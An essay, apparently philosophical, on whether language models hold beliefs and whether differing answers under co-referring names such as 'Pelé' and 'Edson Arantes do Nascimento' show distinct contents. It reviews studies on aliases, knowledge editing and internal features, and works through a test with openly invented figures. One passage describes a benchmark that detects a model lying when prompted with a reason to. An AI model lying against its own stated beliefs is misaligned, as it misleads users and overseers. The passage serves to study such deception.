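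Whether a language model has beliefs in the full sense depends largely on how demanding that sense is. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against what they believe, and some philosophers include this in their account of belief. Grzankowski and colleagues defend attributing beliefs to models in a less demanding sense, which they take from Jerry Fodor. To have an "F-belief" that p is to have an internal state with the content p that plays the right part in causing behaviour. They argue that this would be a real mental state even if human belief involves more. Researchers test whether a model uses a marker by altering it and seeing whether the model's answers change, and these experiments also test for F-beliefs.

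### Whether a model's assertions express beliefs

The disquotation principle lets us infer belief only from sincere assent. To apply it to a model, we need to know whether the model asserts anything and, if so, whether its assertions are sincere. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half conflicts with the act of asserting the first.

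In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, understand this connection. They chose 200 statements generated by a language model, such as "The side gate is closed", and had a fictional speaker, Robin, add "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". Overall, the models ranked the results as people do, with the "that's okay" version as the most sensible, Moore's kind of sentence next and the contradiction last. Rewording the sentence made little difference for most models.

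The researchers then had Robin read the statement aloud from a worksheet and add "but I don't believe that" as her own comment, so she was no longer asserting the first half. The models' acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. Acceptance of the version with "that's okay" rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. Most models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting the statement, not just to a familiar string of words.

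The next experiment suggests this sensitivity is fairly shallow. The researchers asked each model what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, which situation she was probably in when she said a given sentence. In one situation, she has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models predicted that she would say the walkway was not safe, and ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when given this sentence, the same models answered that she might well be in that situation.

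The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion, although such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer. When the models had no information about Robin's situation, they rejected the sentence by citing a rule in 70% of the samples, often naming Moore. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and do not work it out from what assertion requires of a speaker.

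All these questions were about Robin, so the study does not directly test whether a model's own assertions express beliefs. Someone can know that assertions are supposed to express beliefs and still lie, and a young child can speak sincerely without being able to explain the rule. A more direct test would compare a model's assertions with an internal marker that meets the four criteria, and check whether they still agree when the model has a reason to say something else. Until researchers have such a marker, a "yes" about Pelé and a "no" about Edson Arantes do Nascimento are evidence of how the model will answer when each name is used, and only weaker evidence that it believes one thing and disbelieves the other.

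## Whether differing responses can show differing contents in a model

Suppose a language model says that Pelé was born in the Brazilian town of Três Corações and denies that Edson Arantes do Nascimento was born there. Both names refer to the same footballer, so one of the answers is wrong. Under the difference test, the two answers are evidence of two contents only if a single rational thinker gave both at the same time, understood both sentences and answered sincerely. These conditions are harder to check in a model than in a person, but a researcher can repeat a conversation with a model hundreds of times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person.

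### One thinker

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses which entity, if any, a model's mental states would belong to. One candidate is the model itself, meaning the weights and the computation they define. Chalmers rejects this candidate partly because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different conversations. A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because one server can handle many conversations at once and a single conversation can move between servers.

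Several recent proposals tie the thinker to a conversation instead. One candidate is a single model running a single conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation thread, which can continue even if the software switches to another model partway through. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the computation for each token also draws on internal activity from earlier tokens. For example, when Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. This is good evidence of continuity while one model is running, but a new model has to read the transcript and build up its own internal activity.

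The thinker might also be a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which a conversation gradually drew a model away from its assistant persona until it claimed to be conscious. They also cite evidence that a model's internal marker for true claims can change with the persona, so two personas might have different beliefs. Ordinary role-play seems to matter less, since models playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin largely kept their representations of what is true. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) questions whether a model plays one definite character at any point, and describes it as maintaining a distribution over possible characters.

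A researcher can avoid choosing between most of these views by asking one model about both names in the same conversation, keeping it in its usual assistant role throughout. The same weights, conversation and persona then produce both answers. This design would fail only if a thinker lasted no longer than the computation for a single token.

### One time

A model, like a person, answers one question before the other. Branquinho, in *On the Individuation of Fregean Propositions*, allows for this delay as long as the thinker has not changed her mind in between. To check this with a model, a researcher can ask about Pelé, then about Edson Arantes do Nascimento, then about Pelé again. If the last answer matches the first, the model is unlikely to have changed its mind.

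Another method is to copy the conversation and ask about a different name in each copy, so that both answers start from the same state. The copies should not reason separately before they answer. Smolin and Wilder compared answers given after different stretches of reasoning about one case, and about half of the variation came from differences between those stretches. Two copies might also count as two thinkers, so this method can support the single-conversation design but not replace it.

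Repeating the questions raises Speaks's problem of how to tell when two uses of a sentence have the same sense. A researcher who pools answers from hundreds of conversations assumes that "Pelé" has the same sense for the model in all of them. That seems fairly safe when the conversations start from the same weights and the same text. The model's answers still have to differ within single conversations, and repetition shows only that the difference was not due to chance.

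### Sincere assent and understanding

We can infer belief from assent by disquotation only if the assent is sincere. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed a method for telling when a model is lying. They ask it about a claim three times neutrally, and add two indirect questions if the claim is simply true or false. They then compare its answers with what it writes when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the claim.

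That rule suits their purpose, but it would hide a Frege case. If one neutral question used "Pelé" and another used his full name, conflicting answers would count as the absence of a belief. Yet Lois Lane has beliefs about Superman, even though she would answer differently if he were called Clark Kent. Researchers should therefore check that answers are consistent under each name separately. Asking for a probability is a good way to do this. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability predicted the model's other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did.

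Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that a model does not assent to anything, because it does not know that its inputs express questions or that its outputs are answers. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers calling such outputs "quasi-assertions" but denies that a lack of intentions alone makes them a different way of passing on knowledge. Travellers can learn from an airport announcement made by either an employee or a computer. But the difference test is about what the speaker accepts, so a sceptic about models' beliefs can agree that their outputs are informative and still refuse to apply the test.

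Understanding is also difficult to check. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that exams work for people because a few well-chosen questions are hard to answer without understanding the concept. The same questions may be a poor test of models if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not. Using a name requires less understanding, since Luke could use "Peano" to refer to the mathematician while knowing almost nothing about him. It should be enough if the model can answer some simple questions that use each name.

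The researcher must also check which person the model associates with each name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Obama", which can refer to Barack or Michelle depending on the context. Pelé had a son called Edson who was also a footballer. If the model interprets the question about Edson Arantes do Nascimento as being about the son, its two answers are about different people and do not conflict.

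### A rational difference

Sally could not have worked out that Rosamond Smith was Joyce Carol Oates just by thinking. The researcher can test whether the same is true of a model by letting it reason at length, without a search engine, before it answers. If it works out that the two names belong to one man, its original responses differed because it failed to use information it already had.

The model should also reason correctly about identities in general. To test this, the researcher can invent two names, tell the model that they belong to one person, describe the person under one name and ask about them under the other. If the model often fails at this, its differing responses about Pelé under different names could be another failure of the same kind.

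Models sometimes respond differently to two versions of a question that should get the same answer. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the decision was described as a bet, even though the possible gains and losses were equivalent. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models. It would be strange to conclude that the weaker models had one belief about a patient for bets and another for everything else. A difference between a model's responses to two co-referring names is therefore evidence of different contents only if it is larger than the difference that rewording produces under one name.

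### A worked example with invented figures

The following procedure combines these checks. All the numbers are invented. Current models can almost certainly identify Pelé by either name, so a real study would need less famous people.

1. Write five versions of the question whether Pelé was born in Três Corações, and the same five with his full name.
2. Run 100 conversations for each version. Ask about both names in every conversation, starting with "Pelé" in half of them, and then ask whether the names belong to the same man.
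3. Repeat this with the model reasoning before each answer.
4. In new conversations, tell the model that the names belong to one man, and ask about the birthplace using only the full name.

Suppose the model says yes in 92% of the 500 conversations when the question uses the name "Pelé" and in 31% when it uses "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", a gap of 61 percentage points. Across the five versions of the question, the figure ranges from 88% to 95% for "Pelé" and from 24% to 37% for the full name, so rewording the question while keeping the same name changes the result by at most 13 points. *Same Answer, Different Future* uses a similar baseline, measuring how much four wordings of the same information change a model's answer before deciding whether two results are equivalent.

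The averages also show that the model gives conflicting answers within the same conversation. If it says yes about Pelé in 92% of conversations and yes about Edson Arantes do Nascimento in only 31%, it must say yes for the first name but not the second in at least 61%.

The table shows the four possible explanations for a difference between the names and the percentage of "yes" answers that each might produce. The "other fact" is that a man with this full name was once Brazil's sports minister, as Pelé was in the 1990s.

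| Explanation | Birthplace, "Pelé" | Birthplace, full name | Birthplace, full name, after reasoning | Other fact, full name | Birthplace, full name, once told the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 55 | 49 | 53 | 90 | 54 |
| Fact never learned under the full name | 92 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 90 |
| Fact stored but not reached | 92 | 31 | 88 | 90 | 91 |
| Stable Frege case | 92 | 31 | 35 | 90 | 90 |

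In the noise case, the gap between the names is only 6 points, which rewording could easily produce. Telling the model that the names refer to the same person makes no difference, because it has no settled view about Pelé's birthplace to carry over from one name to the other.

If the model never learned the fact under the full name, it may be guessing. In the table it also guesses about the sports minister, which suggests that it does not know the name well enough to have an attitude to either claim. Once it learns that the man is Pelé, it can use what it knows about him. A missing fact does not always rule out a Frege case, though. Sally doubted that Smith was signing books partly because nobody had told her he was. The test is whether the model knows the name well enough to doubt the claim rather than guess.

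A model can also store a fact that is hard for it to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the text that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it that varied in wording and direction. A model might be able to say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to say which band played its first gig there.

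The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a strong model's answer can change with the name, and failed recall is a serious possible explanation. The researcher can check for it by asking the model to complete a passage about the birthplace that uses the full name. A study that never lets the model reason will probably overcount Frege cases.

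In a stable Frege case, the model uses both names competently and the split survives long reasoning. When asked, it usually says that the names belong to different men or that it cannot tell. Perhaps it learned about a footballer from sports reports and about a minister from official documents, much as Peter learned of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician. The split should close when the model learns that the footballer and the minister are the same man.

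The last step needs a control, because a model may answer "yes" more often after being told that someone was a famous footballer. If it is told instead that the full name belongs to Garrincha, a Brazilian footballer born elsewhere, the number of "yes" answers should not rise.

### When the answers match

A model that gives the same answer under both names may still have two separate beliefs. *Same Answer, Different Future* gives a general reason for caution about matching answers. An observer who knows nothing about a coin's bias and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses should predict heads with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5. But if the next toss lands heads, the first prediction rises to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51.

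The researchers gave nine models, with between 8 billion and 397 billion weights, information about a coin. They used four kinds of text: a list of tosses, a summary of the totals, a source's estimate, or an instruction to assume a certain probability. In some models they also altered the internal activity, by pushing it towards heads or tails or by copying in activity produced by a longer list of tosses. They measured each model's prediction by the probability it gave to heads on the next toss and by its answer to a question about the coin. Then they added the same new tosses, usually sixteen, and measured how far the prediction moved.

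From this they calculated the weight of the original belief, which is the number of new tosses it is worth:

*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

Here *m* is the number of new tosses, *a* is how strongly the final prediction still depends on the proportion of heads in the original evidence, and *S* is how strongly it depends on the new tosses. For an ideal observer, the weight *w* equals the number of original tosses, so a list of 64 tosses and a summary of those tosses should both have a weight of 64.

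The researchers compared lists and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to almost the same estimate. After the same 16 new tosses, the two estimates diverged in five of the six models in this comparison. In four of them, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In the fifth, the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far. Across all nine models, the 64 tosses had a weight of 20 to 53 as a list and 9 to 151 as a summary. These weights were no closer to 64 in the largest models than in the smallest.

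Altering the internal activity of two small models led them to make the same prediction as a real list of tosses would have, but adding sixteen new tosses removed most of this effect. Adding a passage of the same length about a town library did not, so the effect shrank because of the new evidence and not just the extra text.

Models do not always weight lists and summaries differently. When three of the nine models reasoned first and wrote down the totals, they gave both forms a weight of 58 to 67. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

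The paper counts two states as the same belief only if they agree however the researcher measures them, both now and after the same new evidence, which is a stricter standard than having the same content. The list and the summary can both lead a model to believe that the coin has a 55% chance of landing heads, but the model then holds one belief more firmly than the other. Different reactions to new evidence therefore do not establish that the contents differ. A researcher also cannot infer the same content from matching answers, because the model might still respond differently to something new.

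For names, the useful test is whether evidence about Pelé also changes the model's answers about Edson Arantes do Nascimento. Suppose the model gives Três Corações as the birthplace under both names because it learned the fact twice, from unrelated texts. The researcher then gives it a newly discovered document placing Pelé's birth in Bauru, the city where he grew up. If the share of "yes" answers about Três Corações falls from 92% to 40% for "Pelé" but only from 92% to 91% for the full name, the model would be accepting one sentence and doubting the other, and the difference test would apply. To rule out the possibility that the model just holds the belief more firmly under the full name, the researcher should also present the document using that name and check that "yes" answers fall about as much as they did for "Pelé".

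### What each position concludes

If a model meets all the conditions and shows a stable Frege case, proponents of the main positions would describe its beliefs about the birthplace as follows.

| Position | The model's two beliefs | What a linguistic community is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Fregean | Different contents | Nothing, if the aim is only to show a difference |
| Burgean | Different contents | Settling which contents they are |
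| Russellian | One content, taken in two ways | Connecting both names with Pelé |
| Two-content | Different narrow contents, same wide content | The wide content |

To show that the contents differ, the Fregean needs only the model's own attitudes and the premise that no rational thinker believes and doubts the same content at once. Whether the names co-refer does not matter, since names for two different men would also have different contents.

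A follower of Burge can accept the model's differing responses as evidence of two contents but would deny that they settle what those contents are. A second model might respond in exactly the same way but have been trained on the writings of a community that used "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" for somebody else. The belief it expresses with that name would be about another man, just as the patient in Burge's imagined community has beliefs about a different ailment. This argument assumes that a model can acquire concepts from the people whose writing it learned from, which is a stronger claim than that its words inherit their reference from those people.

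Russellians can accept all the experimental results and attribute the differing responses to guises, which in a model might be different patterns of internal activity. But they can say that the beliefs have one content only if both names refer to Pelé when the model uses them. The model's responses cannot show this, since the model treats the names as belonging to two men. A model trained on text is connected to Pelé through people who used both names for him. Training on photographs might add a more direct connection, but people also wrote the captions that link the photographs to the names.

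On the two-content view, the model's internal states determine the narrow contents, and the history of the names helps determine the wide content. A narrow content can still be partly about other speakers. If the model thinks of Pelé as whoever people call "Pelé", its way of thinking of him involves those people, but the narrow content would be the same even if they did not exist.

More experiments of this kind would not settle the disagreement between Fregeans and Russellians. Branquinho holds that the difference test can only "ratify previous verdicts on the identity or distinctness of propositions", and that those verdicts come from some theory of content. On his view, a rational thinker can have conflicting attitudes to two contents because the contents are distinct, not the other way round. A Russellian starts from a different theory, and so has no reason to take the conflict as a sign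 of distinct contents.

The comparison also bears on the suggestion that models are a simpler case than people because no linguistic community fixes their states. Without a community, the Fregean could still conclude that the model has two contents, and the two-content theorist that it has two narrow contents, but it would be hard to say what made both names refer to the same footballer. Anyone who describes the example as a Frege case about Pelé is already relying on how human speakers use his names.

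## What models do when only the name changes

No published experiment seems to combine all the checks in the Pelé example, but researchers have run several of them separately. They have asked models the same question under two names, in two wordings and in two languages. They have also changed a fact under one name and checked whether it also changed under another, and compared the internal activity that different names produce.

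### One fact under two names

Wikipedia redirects readers who look up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* uses these redirects to build RedirectQA, a set of questions in which only the name changes. The researchers took 14,672 facts of 16 kinds, such as a person's occupation or city of birth, and matched each article's title with other names for the same subject, giving 15,888 pairs of questions with the same correct answer. They dropped any alternative name that was also the standard label for something else.

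They got the idea from a pilot with Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023. In 23.7% of 14,489 pairs, the model was right under one name and wrong under the other. That figure understates the effect, because the model was wrong under both names in almost half of the pairs, and these counted as consistent. Of the 7,106 pairs where it was right under the article's title, it was wrong under the other name in about 40%. In another 608 pairs, it was right only under the other name. The same model made both kinds of error in the main study. It correctly called David Guetta a DJ but said that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, was an actor. It also said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly said that Pepillo II, another name for him, played soccer.

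The main study covered 13 models. They were most consistent with variant spellings, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee", and least consistent with aliases and abbreviations. Common errors, such as misspellings, fell in between. The models were especially inconsistent with initials and less so with longer versions of a name, perhaps because the extra words helped to identify the subject. Within a model family, larger models tended to be more consistent. The pattern was much the same when the researchers reworded all the questions.

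Noise alone would not produce this pattern, since it should affect variant spellings as much as aliases. But it could still explain some of the individual differences, because the study does not report how often answers changed when only the wording did. Ignorance is also possible, since a model that had never connected "Jack Back" with music would have to guess, and "actor" looks like a guess. Failed access is just as plausible, because the models answered without reasoning first. To show that a model had distinct contents, the researchers would have needed to check that it could use both names competently and that its answers still differed when it reasoned first.

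They asked Pythia-12B directly whether pairs of names belonged together, for example whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times. It said yes to 33% of the true pairs and no to 71% of the false ones, an average accuracy of 52%, where guessing would give 50%. Because it tended to say no to true and false pairs alike, its answers give little evidence about what it takes the names to stand for, or that it is ignorant of the identities as Lois Lane is ignorant that Superman is Clark Kent. It also did about equally well on initials and on long names, so its ability to recognise an identity does not explain why initials caused more trouble in the factual questions.

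All 13 models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest were open models with about 30 billion weights and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on the leading models. The closest evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who found that the strongest models they tested had stored nearly all the facts but needed to reason to recall some of them. I therefore expect a current model to recall more of the aliases without reasoning, and many of the rest when it reasons.

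### Whether models store facts by name

If a model stored what it read about "Jack Back" separately from what it read about "David Guetta", its accuracy on questions about Jack Back would depend on how often that name appeared in the training text, and mentions of "David Guetta" would make no further difference. If the model had merged everything it read about the man under both names, only the total number of mentions would matter.

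The RedirectQA researchers tested this on ten models with public training data. They counted how often each subject appeared in total and under each name, using software that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles. They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly accuracy is related to one count when the other is held fixed. The table gives the results for two of the models.

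| Model | Name in the question | Total mentions of the subject | Mentions under this name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Article title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Another name | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Article title | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Another name | 0.065 | 0.114 |

In all ten models, total mentions across names predicted accuracy for both article titles and other names, so what a model reads under one name seems to help it answer questions under another. For names other than the article title, the number of mentions of that particular name also mattered in eight of the ten models. This suggests that models only partly merge the facts they learn under different names.

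However, the correlations are weak. A partial correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Facts about famous subjects may also be easier to guess, and a text that uses a pseudonym often also gives the better-known name. The results count against completely separate storage, but they do not show what connects the names inside the model.

The way a text refers to something may also affect what a model learns from it. *LMEnt* (2025) compared explicit mentions, such as "Donald Trump", with indirect ones, such as "the 47th president". Among facts that appeared more than a thousand times in training, those a model answered correctly were more likely to have been stated with explicit names. The rarest facts showed no such difference. When a model seems to have forgotten a fact, it may therefore in some cases never have learned it under the name used in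 the question.

### Paraphrases and translations

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) tested how much rewording alone can change a model's answers. They had a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 paraphrase or translate a question and then answer both versions. As a baseline, they also asked the original question twice in the same words.

On questions about Olympic medallists in downhill skiing, the model gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when a question was repeated word for word, but only 61.5% of the time when it was paraphrased. When asked who won the women's bronze medal in 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli in response to one wording and Karin Dedler in response to the other. Bad paraphrasing is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because fluent speakers judged the paraphrases largely accurate.

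The baseline shows that the model was not picking names at random each time, but does not rule out ignorance. The researchers used a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most likely answer, so a model that had not learned who won might make one guess for each wording and repeat it. Fewer than 38% of the model's answers to the skiing questions were correct, so many of them were probably guesses.

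Some evidence also points to failed access. GPT-3.5 was usually more accurate when the question was in the language associated with its subject. In Dutch, for example, its accuracy on the birth years of Dutch writers was almost four percentage points above its average across the five languages. Its training data probably contained more about these writers in Dutch, and it could not always use that information when asked in another language.

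Ohmer and colleagues took the idea for their test from Frege and treat consistency across different senses as a sign of understanding. But on Frege's view, someone like Lois can answer differently under two senses without misunderstanding either. GPT-3.5 differs from Lois because it wrote the paraphrases itself. If a person reworded a question while trying to keep its meaning and then gave two different answers, we would suspect confusion rather than ignorance of an identity. The results are therefore poor evidence of distinct contents.

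Translation often changes names as well as wording, as it did for Pierre with "Londres" and "London". *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely recall a fact consistently in two languages unless they represent the entities involved in the same way in both. Prompts that helped a model match these representations also made its answers more consistent, which suggests that the model had often stored the fact but had not connected the names. The cause could still be either failed access or distinct contents, since a stable Frege case should also disappear when the model learns that the names co-refer.

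The language of the question may matter less. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models could give a specific, hard-to-guess fact about each of 240 people and other subjects. Translating the question template from English into Chinese changed no group's recognition rate by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an earlier version of the scoring, Chinese questions had seemed to help with Chinese names, but only because they produced longer answers with more chances to score. The small changes in recognition rates weigh against a large effect of language alone, but a group's average can stay the same while the model recognises different members, and translating a template doesn't test the effect of using a second name.

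In some cases a model should perhaps answer differently in two languages. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses surveys about someone who has learned about skiing only from books and videos. About a fifth of English speakers said this person knows how to ski, compared with about 70% of Japanese speakers asked in Japanese. When the surveys described someone who had gained the ability to sing well artificially, without training, nearly 80% of English speakers and fewer than 20% of Japanese speakers said the person knows how to sing well. The researchers conclude that the English and Japanese expressions differ in meaning, although each is the correct translation of the other. If they are right, a correct translation can turn a true sentence into a false one, contrary to a principle that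 Kripke used in Pierre's case.

In 2024 they put both stories to several chatbots, at least five times in each language. Microsoft's Copilot matched the majority answer among speakers of the language every time. ChatGPT, which ran on the same underlying model, answered no to both stories in both languages. Neither ignorance nor failed recall explains Copilot's answers well, because the stories supplied all the relevant facts. Its consistency also makes noise unlikely, though the sample is small. Copilot may have had two contents, but they would be about two different conditions, so its situation is more like that of Burge's patient in the two communities than that of Lois, who has two ways of thinking of one man. The contrast with ChatGPT also suggests that a developer's later training can create or remove a difference between a model's answers in two languages.

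### Facts that researchers change under one name

Researchers can also edit a fact in a model and test whether the change carries over to another name. Chalmers pointed out that the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome affected some related answers but not others. Few researchers have tested edits with a second name. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own editing tests with ten earlier sets, only one of which covers other names for the subject.

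In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) used 120 edits from that set and 120 from another that tests rewording. The table gives the success rates for LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023. ROME and MEMIT change the model's weights, SAKE changes its activations as it runs, and in-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt.

| Method | First set: edited name | First set: another name | Second set: original wording | Second set: reworded |
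|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99% | 73% | 100% | 81% |
| MEMIT | 98% | 79% | 100% | 83% |
| SAKE | 47% | 63% | 98% | 83% |
| In-context editing | 93% | 5% | 100% | 89% |

With ROME and MEMIT, at most about a quarter of the edits failed to carry over to another name. Rewording the question lowered the success rate almost as much in the second set, so much of this loss may not be due to the change of name. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different facts. SAKE did better with another name than with the edited one, so the first two columns probably differ in more than the name.

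The most striking result came from in-context editing, whose success rate fell from 93% to 5% when the name changed but only to 89% when the wording did. The format of the prompt may have led the model to apply the new fact only to the exact name in the prompt. This is more likely than the model not knowing that the names co-refer, because in that case edits made with ROME and MEMIT should also have failed to carry over.

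Even if an edit made using one name clearly failed to carry over to the other, that would be weak evidence that the model had two contents before the edit. Changing a model's weights is more like brain surgery than like giving a person new evidence. Suppose the model had a single stored belief about a footballer, which it could reach from either of his names. If the edit changed only the route from one name, the other name would still lead to the old answer, and the edit itself would have created the split.

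### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to connect two occurrences of the same name. After training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", a model often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Researchers call this the reversal curse. It also affects identity statements, so a model that has learned to continue "A is" with "B" may fail to continue "B is" with "A".

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained small models on invented facts to find out why. For some invented entities, the training data stated every fact in both directions, so the models could learn the general rule. For the others, it stated each fact in one direction, and the researchers tested the opposite one. When every entity had its own single symbol, the models learned the rule well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that a model always ranked the correct answer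 first. Models with the same standard training did not learn the rule when the entities had overlapping two-part names, as humans do.

Wang and Sun suggest two causes. A model may represent Mary Stone one way when it reads her name and another way when it is about to produce it, without connecting the two. And when two people have similar names, what the model learns about one may disturb what it has stored about the other.

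"Mary Stone" has the same sense at the beginning of a sentence as at the end, so the reversal curse shows that a model can perform inconsistently because it fails to access information, even when there is only one name. An experiment on co-referring names should keep the names in the same position in the sentence.

The curse also raises doubts about how much a model learns from an identity statement in its training data. There seems to be no direct study of whether training on "Edson Arantes do Nascimento is Pelé" makes a model apply what it knows about Pelé to questions that use the full name. The test is easier when the prompt includes that sentence, because the model can consult it while answering.

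### Internal features shared by several names

If two names activate the same part of a model, that could explain how information learned under one becomes available under the other. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such a part among a model's neurons, the small units that make up each layer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to him across prompts. They did this for 200 well-known people, places and other subjects. For 99% of them, the neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

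They then changed the neurons' activity to test whether the model used them. When they reversed and strengthened the activity of the Obama neuron, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell to 12% of its normal level, while its score for facts about Trump hardly changed. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 subjects. In another test, they replaced the name in a question with "X" and switched on the matching neuron. The right answer was then among the model's five most likely continuations for 63% of the questions it could answer with the real name, compared with 2% when they switched on another subject's neuron.

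Most variants of "Barack Obama" led to one neuron, variants of "FBI" led to another, and the name of Paris in several languages led to a third. Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons stand for the person or thing rather than a particular string of letters.

The researchers' list of neurons gives some reason for doubt. Troy and Helen of Troy share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activity at the end of the name, so these neurons may respond partly to that word. A harder test would use two names with no words in common, such as "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens". The evidence was also weaker in the other six models the researchers tested.

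*On Entity Identification in Language Models* found that models answer less consistently about things that texts mention in more varied ways, and suggests that confused internal representations cause this. If so, some differences in a model's answers under different names come from a failure to access what it has stored. But whether two names share a feature inside the model would not settle how many contents it has. A person who knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus may still think of the planet in two ways, so a Fregean can accept that two senses lead to one shared feature. Likewise, a Russellian can treat separate features as guises of a single content.

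### Reports of what other people believe

Understanding that Lois has different beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent is different from having such beliefs oneself. A model that swaps the names in a report about Lois has misunderstood the report, but the mistake doesn't show that it has one content for both names. A model could handle such reports perfectly because it was trained on a lot of philosophy, and still fail to connect two names for an obscure footballer.

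*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tested this ability in GPT-2 and BERT, two models from before the chatbot era. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained a name or a description. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent, but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, because she may not know that Gagarin was the first person in space. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the models' internal activity whether the sentences in each pair were equivalent.

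The probe was right 100% of the time for both models, but it could have succeeded just by detecting verbs like "wants". The researchers therefore joined the two kinds of sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the name in only one half. The probe now had to distinguish changes after "speaks" from changes after "wants". Its accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, about the same as guessing.

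Ignorance of the identities probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers used only pairs of names that the models could match when prompted. But the probe read a short numerical summary of each sentence, and the models may have had the information in a form the probe could not detect. The paper also reports that the models might be able to learn the distinction with further training. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

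Newer studies mostly test whether a model separates a person's beliefs from the facts. KaBLE, a 2025 set of tests by Suzgun and colleagues, found that models often fail to acknowledge a belief the user has just stated if it is false. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) extends this work from the verb "believe" to 18 verbs, varies whether the instructions require, permit or forbid fact-checking, and finds that a model's success depends on the phrasing. The paper describes the error as checking the claim when the user asked only about their own belief. This could be a habit from training rather than a failure to understand belief. Any single error could also be noise, but ignorance of the facts is not a good explanation, because the model needs only the user's statement to answer correctly.

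Two studies of models' internal activity suggest that even fairly small models can distinguish beliefs from facts. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short texts in which a cup was one colour in reality and another in a painting, a film or somebody's belief. They found a small part of the activity that controls which colour the model reports. Once they had learned to control it in one context, they could also use it to change the model's answers in the others. In the companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), they asked for the colour in three ways and found that a model gives the real colour when the question mentions neither belief nor reality.

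Both studies show that models can store what colour Anna thinks a cup is without mixing it up with the cup's real colour. But the cup is always called "the cup", so the experiments do not test whether a model swaps names only when it should. To test this, researchers could tell a model that Lois believes Superman is strong and that Superman is Clark Kent, and then ask whether she believes Clark Kent is strong. They would have to decide how to score the answer, since most people would say no but Salmon would say yes.
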